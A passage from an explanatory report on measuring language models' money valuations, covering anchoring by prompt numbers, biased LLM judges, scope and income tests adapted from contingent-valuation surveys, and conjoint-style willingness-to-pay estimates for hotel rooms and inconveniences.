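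The same distinction helps explain the conflicting claims about reasoning. Lou and Sun asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the forecast, or to reflect on their answer and correct it. None of these instructions clearly reduced the pull of the forecasts. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, call reasoning the most promising remedy. Reasoning can show a model that a slot machine has nothing to do with a pelican's weight, but it gives the model no reason to dismiss an expert's forecast.

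However, the evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker than it looks. In Huang and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o was anchored on 22 of the 60 comparison questions, Qwen3 on 20 and DeepSeek-R1 on 19. Differences this small could be chance, and the models differ in much more than whether they reason.

Huang and colleagues also tried six remedies on two small models. The most successful was a two-step prompt that had the model set a standard to guide its thinking and then answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share hardly changed (40.0% and 40.8%), because fewer comparison questions were anchored but more unrelated-number questions were. Asking the model to think carefully, giving it a second attempt, changing how it chose tokens and training it further on unanchored answers had little effect or made anchoring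 worse. Adding background knowledge raised Llama's share to 50.5%.

On ten questions, they traced the anchor's influence through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found it mainly in the first half. They suggest that reasoning helps because the text a model writes adds other content that weakens this early influence. The anchor also appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model wasn't anchored, though this is only a correlation. The early location may not generalize beyond Llama models. Owusu and colleagues also found it in Llama models, but they traced the effect in Qwen models to middle and late layers.

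Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. This complicates a distinction between irrelevant and informative numbers, because an opening offer gives some information about what the other side will accept. Overall, reasoning seems worth trying to reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers, but it may not work for a particular model and task, so it needs testing there.

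### Asking for several estimates

Another possible remedy is to ask the model for several estimates in one answer, since some may fall further from the anchor. Jhang asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and calculated the weighted average. In a different part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for one number.

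Asking for five estimates instead of one had different effects on anchoring in different models. For the small model Qwen3 8B, the log-scale anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946, which is practically copying the anchor, to 0.338, which is still clear anchoring. For gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Neither change was part of a confirmatory test, so both need repeating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed little anchoring by random numbers with one estimate, and a confirmatory test found no reliable change for Sonnet 5.5 with five.

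Asking for several estimates can also make other answers worse. Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked how probable the event was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 percentage points, perhaps because the model spread its estimates out when only one value made sense. For Sonnet 5.5, the same change reduced the error by 4.2 points.

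In a follow-up on other probability questions, asking for weights raised the average error by 2 to 3 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same five estimates changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from the request for weights, which changed the estimates themselves. Five estimates in one answer also can't replace repeated runs, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context, so they aren't independent.

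### Earlier scores and scored examples

A prompt that asks for a rating may contain anchors, such as an earlier judge's score, the ratings of previous texts in the same conversation, or past purchases shown as examples. The endpoints of the scale can also act as anchors, because the model reads them before it answers.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier score affected the ratings of eight judges. The judges rated 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, with an acceptance threshold of 4. One prompt contained only the text and the rubric. Another also included a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and a previous score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The study made 192,000 calls. The table shows how the extra lines changed the results.

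| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Among the decreases, Gemma-2-9B's results show that even a small change in score can matter if many texts score near the threshold.

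The presence of an earlier score seems to have mattered more than its size. In closer tests, most clearly with GPT-4.1, adding the extra lines changed the score probabilities markedly, but varying the number between 0 and 3.99 changed them much less. Every number in that range implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text, and the models may have responded to that. An anchoring index based on two such scores would be close to zero despite this effect, as in the last row of the table of river valuations.

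The judges were not told that the score was random, so lowering their own scores may have been reasonable. It is still a fault in a system that needs an independent second opinion. On real classification data with human labels, adding an earlier verdict prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.2% of correct judgements to the wrong label given in that verdict. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the extra lines reduced the effect on scores, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested these remedies on only one model and one scoring task.

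The problem also arises when one conversation covers several items. Valencia-Clavijo cites studies in which ratings of one attribute influenced ratings of the next, and in which relevance scores for earlier documents influenced those for later ones.

The effect of a reference answer with a score attached is harder to assess. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added a model answer labelled with the top score of 5 to the prompts of five judges. This changed 35% to 49% of the scores, even though the texts and the rubric stayed the same. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% of the scores, while reordering the rubric or replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 28%.

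However, the prompt used for comparison had no reference answer. The change therefore combines the effects of the reference answer's content and its score. Some of the change may be an improvement, because earlier work found that reference answers make judges more accurate. To isolate the score's effect, a researcher would have to show the same reference answer with and without its score.

### How to find and limit anchoring

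The easiest protection is to remove numbers that the model doesn't need. A researcher should list every number in the full prompt, including system instructions, examples and lines added by software. Earlier scores and attempt counts can usually be removed. Each item should have its own conversation, so that the prompt contains no previous ratings.

For the remaining numbers, and for prompts whose content will vary in use, a test can follow these steps:

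1. Choose questions like those in the main study, and drop any with a fixed answer that the model already knows.
2. Run each question without an anchor, repeating it often enough to see how much the answer varies by chance.
3. Add an unrelated number that the prompt declares to be random, once low and once high. The two should be far apart, because dividing by a small gap magnifies random variation. If the median shifts by $20 between identical runs, anchors $40 apart can produce an index of 0.5 by chance, but anchors $400 apart only 0.05.
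4. Calculate the index for each question, keep its sign, and compare both answers with the control.
5. Repeat the test with the same numbers attributed to a reliable source. A high index is acceptable here, if the model should take such information into account.
6. Test numbers that belong to the task separately. For an earlier score, compare a low score, a high score and none, and include scores on both sides of any threshold.

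If random numbers clearly move the answers, telling the model to ignore them is not enough. The researcher can try a reasoning model, or ask for several estimates, and then repeat the whole test to see whether the change lowered the index without making other answers worse.

Another option is to show the model a low and a high number together, but this works only if the answer it would otherwise give falls between them. In Lou and Sun's tests, showing both numbers brought GPT-4 close to its original answer on 8 of 12 questions. On another question, both forecasts were too high, and GPT-4's answer rose from 234,700 without them to about 453,500 with both.

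If a number has to stay in the prompt, such as the proposed cost of a policy, the researcher should vary it over a plausible range and report how the valuation changes. A valuation elicited with only one figure in the prompt may largely reflect that figure.

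## Testing whether valuations respond to quantity, price and income

A random number in the prompt should not affect a valuation, but an adviser should usually give a different answer if a clean-up covers ten lakes instead of five, costs $2,000 instead of $200, or is paid for by a household with half the income. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether survey answers respond to such differences. Most of the argument has been about quantity, because people's stated values sometimes hardly change with the quantity offered.

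### The birds study and the dispute over surveys

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon commissioned after the Exxon Valdez spill. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta the most they would pay for covers over ponds of waste oil, which kill migratory waterfowl that land in them. Three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many deaths the covers would prevent each year.

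| Deaths prevented | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $187 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $132 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $166 | 281 |

Preventing a hundred times as many deaths raised the mean by $8 and left the median unchanged. Economists call this scope insensitivity. Individual answers varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate increase. The standard deviations imply a standard error of about $15 for the difference, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as $37, which would still be a small response to a hundredfold change.

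The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel to advise it on whether such surveys could count in damage claims. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found the birds result hard to explain as rational choices. They added that respondents may have thought both programmes were equally negligible, because the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%".

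The panel decided against taking people's stated values as given, however odd, because nobody can check such values from outside, so "some form of internal consistency is the least we would need". It concluded that careful surveys could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, but it would judge a survey "unreliable" if the answers responded inadequately to the size of the damage. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* reports that showing that answers do respond to the size of the damage has come to be called a scope test.

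Defenders of the surveys blamed poor questionnaires. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, cited more than 30 scope tests that used separate samples for each quantity. He also re-examined the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's claim that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small area, and found a 50% difference when he read the values off Kahneman's own graph. Respondents may also reject the researcher's premise. If a reserve protects five endangered species and researchers ask one group to pay for protecting only two, that group may reason that the reserve will save all five anyway.

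Critics later judged that only a little more than a third of scope studies clearly passed. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, objects that they classed a study as "mixed" if it openly reported how its result varied under different assumptions. Neither side is disinterested, since by Whitehead's account BP funded these critics after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill and he worked on the damage assessment for the State of Florida. The results vary too much to justify rejecting all such surveys or exempting any one of them from the test. The same caution makes sense for language models, because a model that passes for one good may fail for another.

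### Three tests of increasing strictness

The most lenient test concerns only direction. If a larger good L contains a smaller good S, then willingness to pay (WTP), the highest price at which the good is still worth choosing, should satisfy:

WTP(L) ≥ WTP(S)

The larger good must contain the smaller one, because ten distant lakes may reasonably be worth less than five nearby ones. Equal values are allowed, since a household might get nothing from the extra amount. The means in the birds study are equal within the margin of error, so it passes this test.

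A stricter test requires the value to rise by a plausible amount. Whitehead proposes judging this with the scope elasticity, which compares the percentage change in value with the percentage change in quantity. For large changes, logarithms are convenient:

Scope elasticity = ln(WTP_L / WTP_S) / ln(Q_L / Q_S)

Q is the quantity. An elasticity of 1 means value is proportional to quantity, and 0 means quantity has no effect. The means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give an elasticity of ln(88/80) / ln(100) = 0.02, so ten times as many birds would add about 5% to the value.

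Value need not be proportional to quantity. If it were, a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000. A second clean river near a town adds less than the first, because people already have somewhere to swim, and paying for one programme leaves less money for the next. But Arrow and colleagues thought it unreasonable for the value of additional units to fall very abruptly, and in the birds study it fell from $80 for the first 2,000 birds to roughly nothing for the next 18,000. Carson stresses that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, so calling a result "implausible" always involves judgement.

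The strictest test is adding-up, which requires the values of the parts to sum to the value of the whole:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is provided and paid for)

The condition on B is essential. Suppose a household would pay $300 for a clean river alone and $250 for a clean lake alone, but only $150 for the lake once it has the river and has paid for it. The household should then be willing to pay $450 for both. A researcher who asked about each separately would get a total of $550 and might wrongly conclude that the household was inconsistent.

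A survey by Desvousges, Mathews and Train in 2015 led to a dispute over this condition. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality”*, reproduced their estimates of $201 for a whole programme and $610 for the sum of its four parts. He argues that the questionnaire never explained that the earlier parts were already in place and paid for, and that theory predicts a sum above the whole when this isn't explained. With other statistical methods, two of three comparisons showed no significant difference between the sum and the whole. This is weak support for the survey, because Whitehead attributes the result largely to poor data and wide margins of error.

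Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept that the adding-up test follows from standard theory but point to practical problems, such as requiring people to absorb a long description of things that have supposedly already happened. Models can easily read an extra paragraph, so the test may suit them better, provided they take the earlier payment into account.

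### A water-quality vote for six models

Alexander and Kling tested whether models' valuations change in the expected direction, using a survey that Kling and others published in 2023. The original respondents lived in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. They voted on policies to improve local or regional waters, whose condition was graded from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded).

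The models had to advise a household of four. They could reason freely but had to finish with a Yes or No vote on a tax that the household would pay every year for five years. Nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions:

- *Improvement:* raising every area by one level, raising all areas below Level 3 to Level 3, or raising all areas below Level 2 to Level 2. The Level 2 policy delivers everything in the Level 3 policy and more.
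- *Region:* the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which contains the household's watershed and is about 25 times larger.

Each of the nine scenarios was combined with ten tax amounts, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes: $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Six models each voted ten times independently on every combination, giving 16,200 votes, of which two were unreadable. An exploratory round covered the two single watersheds at the $75,000 income. Before running the rest, Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions for income and for the full region.

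The study turned votes into values in two ways. One is the median rule, which sets willingness to pay (WTP) at the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes. If 7 of 10 votes are yes at one tax and 4 of 10 at the next, WTP is the second tax. If at least half the votes are still yes at $3,000, the top of the range, the value is censored, meaning it lies above $3,000.

The second method fits a logit curve to all 100 votes for a scenario at one income:

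Pr(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

The log-odds of a yes vote are α − βt. They start at α when the policy is free and fall by β for every dollar of tax. At the tax where yes and no are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so:

WTP = α / β

If α = 2.4 and β = 0.002, WTP is 2.4 / 0.002 = $1,200. The curve gives 88% yes votes at $200, 50% at $1,200, 17% at $2,000 and 3% at $3,000. If β were only 0.0001, the formula would give $24,000, but the highest price tested would still be $3,000, where the model would vote yes 89% of the time. Alexander and Kling therefore report no value where the price has no clear effect. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a study of simulated choice experiments, similarly leaves WTP undefined unless the price effect is negative and at least twice its standard error.

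### How the models responded to price

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, including those at $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had clear demand curves for both watersheds. At $3,000, the share of yes votes fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

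A flat curve might come from a general bias toward answering "yes" rather than a high valuation. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling have not yet run the test that swaps them. In the logit formula, a constant bias b toward "yes" adds b/β to WTP. With b = 1, this is $500 if β is 0.002 but $10,000 if β is 0.0001. Such a bias would therefore make the newest models' values somewhat too high, but could explain Haiku's entire result.

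The table gives the logit estimates in dollars per year at an income of $75,000, alongside the means from the human survey. Those means average over respondents' own watersheds, which vary in size, so the comparison is approximate. An asterisk marks estimates above the highest tax in the test.

| Region | Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | One level | 1,155 | 1,623 | 3,156* | 316 |
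| Own watershed | To Level 2 | 1,808 | 3,156* | No estimate | 492 |
| Own watershed | To Level 3 | 1,220 | 1,184 | 2,945 | 217 |
| Distant watershed | One level | 462 | 925 | 936 | 165 |
| Distant watershed | To Level 2 | 651 | 801 | 957 | 225 |
| Distant watershed | To Level 3 | 485 | 541 | 617 | 95 |
| Full region | One level | 1,463 | 2,066 | 2,524 | 300 |
| Full region | To Level 2 | 1,753 | 3,156* | No estimate | 463 |
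| Full region | To Level 3 | 1,058 | 1,747 | 2,657 | 207 |

On average, Sonnet 5's values are about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. Arrow and colleagues expected people's hypothetical answers to be too high already, so the models' figures look even more doubtful. The panel also warned that a value can seem reasonable for one programme but absurd when a household faces many. At Sonnet 5's $1,808 a year, ten comparable programmes would take 24% of a $75,000 income.

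### How they responded to quantity

The Level 2 policy contains the Level 3 policy, so its value should be at least as high. The only violation in the experiment under the median rule came from Haiku at the lowest income, and it was small enough to be due to chance. But the newest models tended to respond less strongly than people to the larger policy. People valued the Level 2 policy at 2.2 to 2.4 times the Level 3 policy, depending on the region. The ratio was 1.3 to 1.7 for Sonnet 5 and 1.5 to 2.7 for Terra, whose highest ratio depends on an estimate above $3,000.

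The models also valued the distant watershed less than the household's own. Alexander and Kling could score 33 of the 54 possible comparisons, and all 33 went in the expected direction. They could not score the rest because both values were above $3,000.

Comparing the full region with the household's watershed was a harder test. The region contains the watershed, so improving all of it should be worth at least as much as improving the watershed alone. Under the median rule, Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight. With the logit estimates, only one of those failures was statistically significant. At an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued the Level 3 policy at $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed alone.

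These passes are weaker evidence than they appear. With only ten tax levels, two somewhat different values can fall on the same step, count as equal and therefore pass. Cases where only the region's value is above $3,000 also pass, however far above it is. In the logit estimates, Sonnet 5 values the region less than the watershed in two of three cases, though neither difference is significant.

Another weakness is that the $75,000 votes on the watersheds took place a week before those on the region. Sonnet 5 and Terra were available only under undated names, so either model could have changed in between. At $35,000, where all the votes came from the same round, both models still passed all three comparisons.

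A valuation can rise with quantity, as it should, but respond very weakly. For the one-level improvement, Sonnet 5 estimated $1,155 for the household's own watershed and $1,463 for the whole region, which is about 25 times as large. This gives a scope elasticity of ln(1,463/1,155) / ln(25) = 0.07. The rest of the region adds only $308, less than the $462 that Sonnet 5 put on one distant watershed by itself. Some decline in value per unit of area is reasonable because the household will mostly use the water near home, but this much is hard to justify. People's mean for the region was slightly below their mean for their own watershed for all three improvements, though the differences could be due to chance. Because the human answers also show this doubtful pattern, a model that matched them would be reproducing it.

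### How they responded to income

A richer household should be willing to pay more for the same improvement. Willingness to pay never fell with income in the 69 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score, although many values at $200,000 were censored.

Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the newest models' WTP estimates imply income elasticities of 1.0 to 2.2, whereas surveys of people usually find values well below 1. Over this income range, an elasticity of 0.5 would increase WTP by about half, 1.0 would more than double it, and 2.2 would make it more than five times as large.

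These figures also help to test whether the models apply a simple rule of thumb. A rule that assigns a fixed share of income to each policy would produce an elasticity of exactly 1. Most of the range from 1.0 to 2.2 doesn't fit that rule, but it would fit a share that rises with income, and it might fit a rule that subtracts basic living costs first. A researcher could learn more by changing something a crude rule would leave out. Arrow and colleagues wanted surveys to remind people of similar resources that remain undamaged and of other things they could spend the money on. If a model's valuation of a lake stays the same after the prompt adds that three clean lakes lie nearby, the model is probably not taking the details of the case into account.

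### Yes/no votes against open-ended amounts

In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models for the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept, and the answers contradicted the votes.

| Model | Median maximum, across nine scenarios | Yes votes at $3,000, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $575 to $1,650 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $400 to $1,200 | 87% |

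The household in the voting round was poorer, so its votes should have switched to no at a lower price, but they switched at a higher one. Haiku would give a figure of at most $1,650 to a user who asked what to pay, but would say yes to a user who asked whether to accept a $3,000 tax.

Open-ended amounts also changed when the models could reason before answering. Haiku's amounts were 2.8 times as high as when it gave only a figure, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. The study doesn't establish which amounts are better.

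People's answers also conflict between question formats. In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, on preventing damage from oil spills, 34% of respondents voted yes at a price of $1,000, but 3% of those who named their own maximum gave $1,000 or more. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that neither format was better on its own merits, whereas the NOAA panel recommended the vote.

Besides a leaning toward "yes", two other things could explain the models' behaviour. A model may treat the proposed tax as evidence of what the policy is worth, in which case the price acts as an anchor. Or it may consider the benefits in detail but largely ignore the household's budget. Under the panel's guidelines, surveys must ask people why they voted yes or no, and votes are suspect if the explanations don't refer to the cost or value of the programme. A researcher can check a model's reasoning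 in the same way. Reasoning that never mentions the $3,000 would be a warning sign, although reasoning that does mention it may not be what decided the vote.

On this evidence, neither format gives a usable dollar value for models like Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The two newest models' votes do respond to price, but Alexander and Kling did not ask these models the open-ended question, so it is unknown whether their answers would agree across the two formats.

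### Scope tests for other goods

Few scope tests on language models seem to exist. Alexander and Kling discuss earlier studies of models' willingness to pay, but these concern private goods and judge the answers by their consistency or their closeness to human figures. One of them, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that just paraphrasing the question could change the estimates widely. Many choice experiments also use too few quantities to show how value grows with quantity. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* gives each feature only two levels, such as a shorter and a longer flight, and notes that two levels yield a slope, "not a valuation curve".

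The water-quality results therefore give little evidence about how a model would value different numbers of lives or animals. A version of the birds study would be easy to run. The researcher would put each number in a separate conversation, since a model that sees 2,000 and 200,000 side by side can make its answers consistent. At least three numbers are needed to see whether the value levels off. The researcher should also change the species and figures, because the original study is famous and the model may know its results. The highest prices should be high enough that most votes are no, and half the prompts should list Yes first.

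The researcher should also decide in advance how much the value ought to rise, which depends on the model's role. For an adviser to a household with a limited budget, a scope elasticity well below 1 is reasonable. It is harder to justify for an adviser to a government agency choosing between rescue programmes. Many people would say that saving one person doesn't make the next person's life less valuable, and on that view 200 lives should count for about a hundred times as much as two.

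## Deriving money values from choices between options with several features

A vote on a tax measures the value of one policy at a time. A travel assistant has to compare hotel rooms that differ in view, floor, cancellation terms and price, and its choices imply a price for each of the other features. Economists estimate these prices with discrete-choice experiments, which market researchers usually call conjoint analysis.

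### From choices to prices

The researcher lists the features and their possible levels, including several prices, and combines them into options. The model then chooses between pairs of options, and the researcher fits the logit rule to its choices, with each option's utility as a weighted sum of its features:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − β_price × price

A feature is worth the price increase that exactly cancels the utility it adds:

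WTP = β_feature / β_price

If free cancellation adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing a room and each extra $100 subtracts 0.5, free cancellation is worth $400 (2 ÷ 0.5 × $100). The noise level scales all of a model's coefficients by the same factor, which makes them hard to compare between models, but dividing one coefficient by another cancels that factor.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* applies this method to rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. Reusens and colleagues combined two views, three floors, five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 and four yes/no features into 480 rooms, and paired them at random into 240 dilemmas. The prompt stated that a user relied on the model for all decisions, and the model had to answer A or B. The main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0.

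One of their values shows how the calculation works. Because floors and dollars have different units, they divided each feature by its standard deviation before fitting the rule, and the formula has to reverse this:

WTP = (β_feature / σ_feature) / (|β_price| / σ_price)

For GPT-4o, the coefficient is 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. The five prices lie 800, 400, 0, 400 and 800 Hong Kong dollars from their mean and occur equally often, so their standard deviation is √(1,600,000 / 5), or about 566. Half the rooms include club access, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Club access therefore adds 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 to the log-odds, and each extra dollar in price subtracts 3.12 / 566 = 0.0055. Dividing the first figure by the second, before rounding, gives a value of HK$1,349 for club access.

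### What three models would pay for a hotel room

The table gives the values in HK$ per night for both orders of the rooms, next to estimates for real guests from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
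| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini bar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

(Llama's second values for view and floor are uncertain. The published coefficients imply 363 and 15, so the study may have swapped two rows.)

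All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues use the human values only to give a sense of scale, not as correct answers.

Some of Llama's values, like some of the estimates for clean water, fall outside the range of prices tested. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no choice could directly test whether the club was worth HK$1,874.

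The fitted model also includes a constant for the room's position, which keeps the average position effect out of the other values. Dividing this constant by the price coefficient gives the position effect in money. Being listed first was worth HK$957 for Llama in one run and HK$662 in the other, more than the harbour view. For Gemini it was worth HK$103 and HK$153. GPT-4o favoured the second room, by HK$22 and HK$133.

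Gemini's values were also the most stable when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, paired the rooms differently or raised the temperature to 0.7. Llama's varied the most, and some paraphrases produced negative values. Quoting the prices in US dollars made little difference overall.

### How descriptions and user profiles changed the values

The original prompt said that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues mentioned only access to the club, the value of that access fell by almost half on average for each model. They also added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, which nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

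These tests change the facts as well as the length of the descriptions. Breakfast at the club is a reason to value it more, whereas the boats' famous owners are mostly irrelevant to their value. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to add words without adding facts. Still, a hotel could profit from this weakness by writing longer and more flattering descriptions.

Information about the user had even larger effects. One set of prompts included three earlier dilemmas in which the user had always chosen the more expensive room. Other prompts described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, or as a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The table shows the value of club access in HK$.

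| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Three expensive past choices | About 12,000 | About 11,500 | About 8,500 | – |
| Student | −190 | 160 | No estimate | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |
| Student and three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | No estimate | 411 (leisure) |

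The values usually moved in the expected direction. A single clear example of a cheap choice lowered every value for Llama and Gemini, but raised most of GPT-4o's.

For the student, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in over 95% of dilemmas, so they chose the more expensive one at most a dozen times. GPT-4o's negative values for the view and a higher floor are too uncertain to show that either feature made it less likely to choose a room. But Llama's negative value for the club was statistically significant, and it is hard to defend as advice because a student loses nothing by being offered free breakfast.

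### When the ratio breaks down

The very large values for the business traveller come mainly from dividing by a small number, as with the tax votes that hardly responded to price. Suppose club access always adds 7.44 to the log-odds and only the effect of price changes.

| Log-odds subtracted per extra HK$1,000 | Implied value of the club |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | HK$1,350 |
| 1.0 | HK$7,440 |
| 0.1 | HK$74,400 |
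| −0.1 | −HK$74,400 |

Price hardly matters in either of the last two rows, so they describe almost identical behaviour, but their values are at opposite extremes. Sampling error can therefore change the value greatly when the price coefficient is small. If the estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the club could be worth anything from about HK$8,300 to HK$74,400. With a standard error of 0.3, the interval includes zero, and the data place no upper limit on the club's value.

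The value of HK$92,562 for the club is better read as a sign that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. That is sensible, because the prompt describes a user whose company pays for everything and who has no reason to save money. When Reusens and colleagues combined this persona with three expensive past choices, Gemini's price coefficient changed sign, as if a higher price made a room better. This made all its values negative, and the study does not report them.

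The opposite problem arose with the student. Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so a larger price coefficient always fits the data slightly better, and the logit fit has no finite solution. The choices show only that no combination of features was worth HK$400, the smallest price difference.

Four smaller or cheaper models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku, gave no usable values even without a persona. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, so its choices contain no information about price or any other feature, and the numerator and denominator of the ratio used to calculate a money value are both close to zero. Other problems among the four models were positive price coefficients and choices that the features explained poorly.

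Besides checking the price coefficient, a researcher should check that the model isn't choosing options only by their position or price, because the formula will often produce a money value even when the model is choosing that way.

### How much compensation an inconvenience requires

The hotel study had to separate the effects of seven features, while a simpler design pairs one inconvenience with one sum of money and varies both amounts. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide whether a user should, for money, wait longer for an appointment, walk to another location, wait longer for a food delivery, or accept a painful electric shock. They tested rewards from €0.10 to €1,000 and asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. They then fitted a logit curve, as with the tax votes, and took the reward accepted half the time as the price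 of the inconvenience.

For an hour's wait, this price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spread was even wider for a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, which Llama 3.3 70B accepted for €1.07 and GPT-4o for €149, while Mixtral 8x22B refused every offer.

Most acceptance curves rose sharply from no to yes as the reward increased, but varying the inconvenience revealed faults that a single price would not show. Llama hardly responded to the length of a wait, accepting about €1 for one hour and for as many as five. In at least one scenario, every model rejected or undervalued money offered for no inconvenience. When asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. People can also be wary of free money, but the prompt gave no sign of a trick. Some models also tended to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly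 smaller ones. A logit curve can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that acceptance never falls as the reward rises.

Cedro and colleagues then changed the prompt for the one-hour wait. The table shows the resulting prices in euros.

| Model | English | English, with reasoning | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | Under 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
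| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | Over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 0.55 | 90.32 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Changing the language usually raised the price, sometimes more than a hundredfold. Cedro and colleagues found that the pattern didn't fit differences in local living costs, which a model could infer from the language. A strong tendency to answer "no" in Chinese or Dutch would also produce the values above €1,000, so those values may not be valuations.

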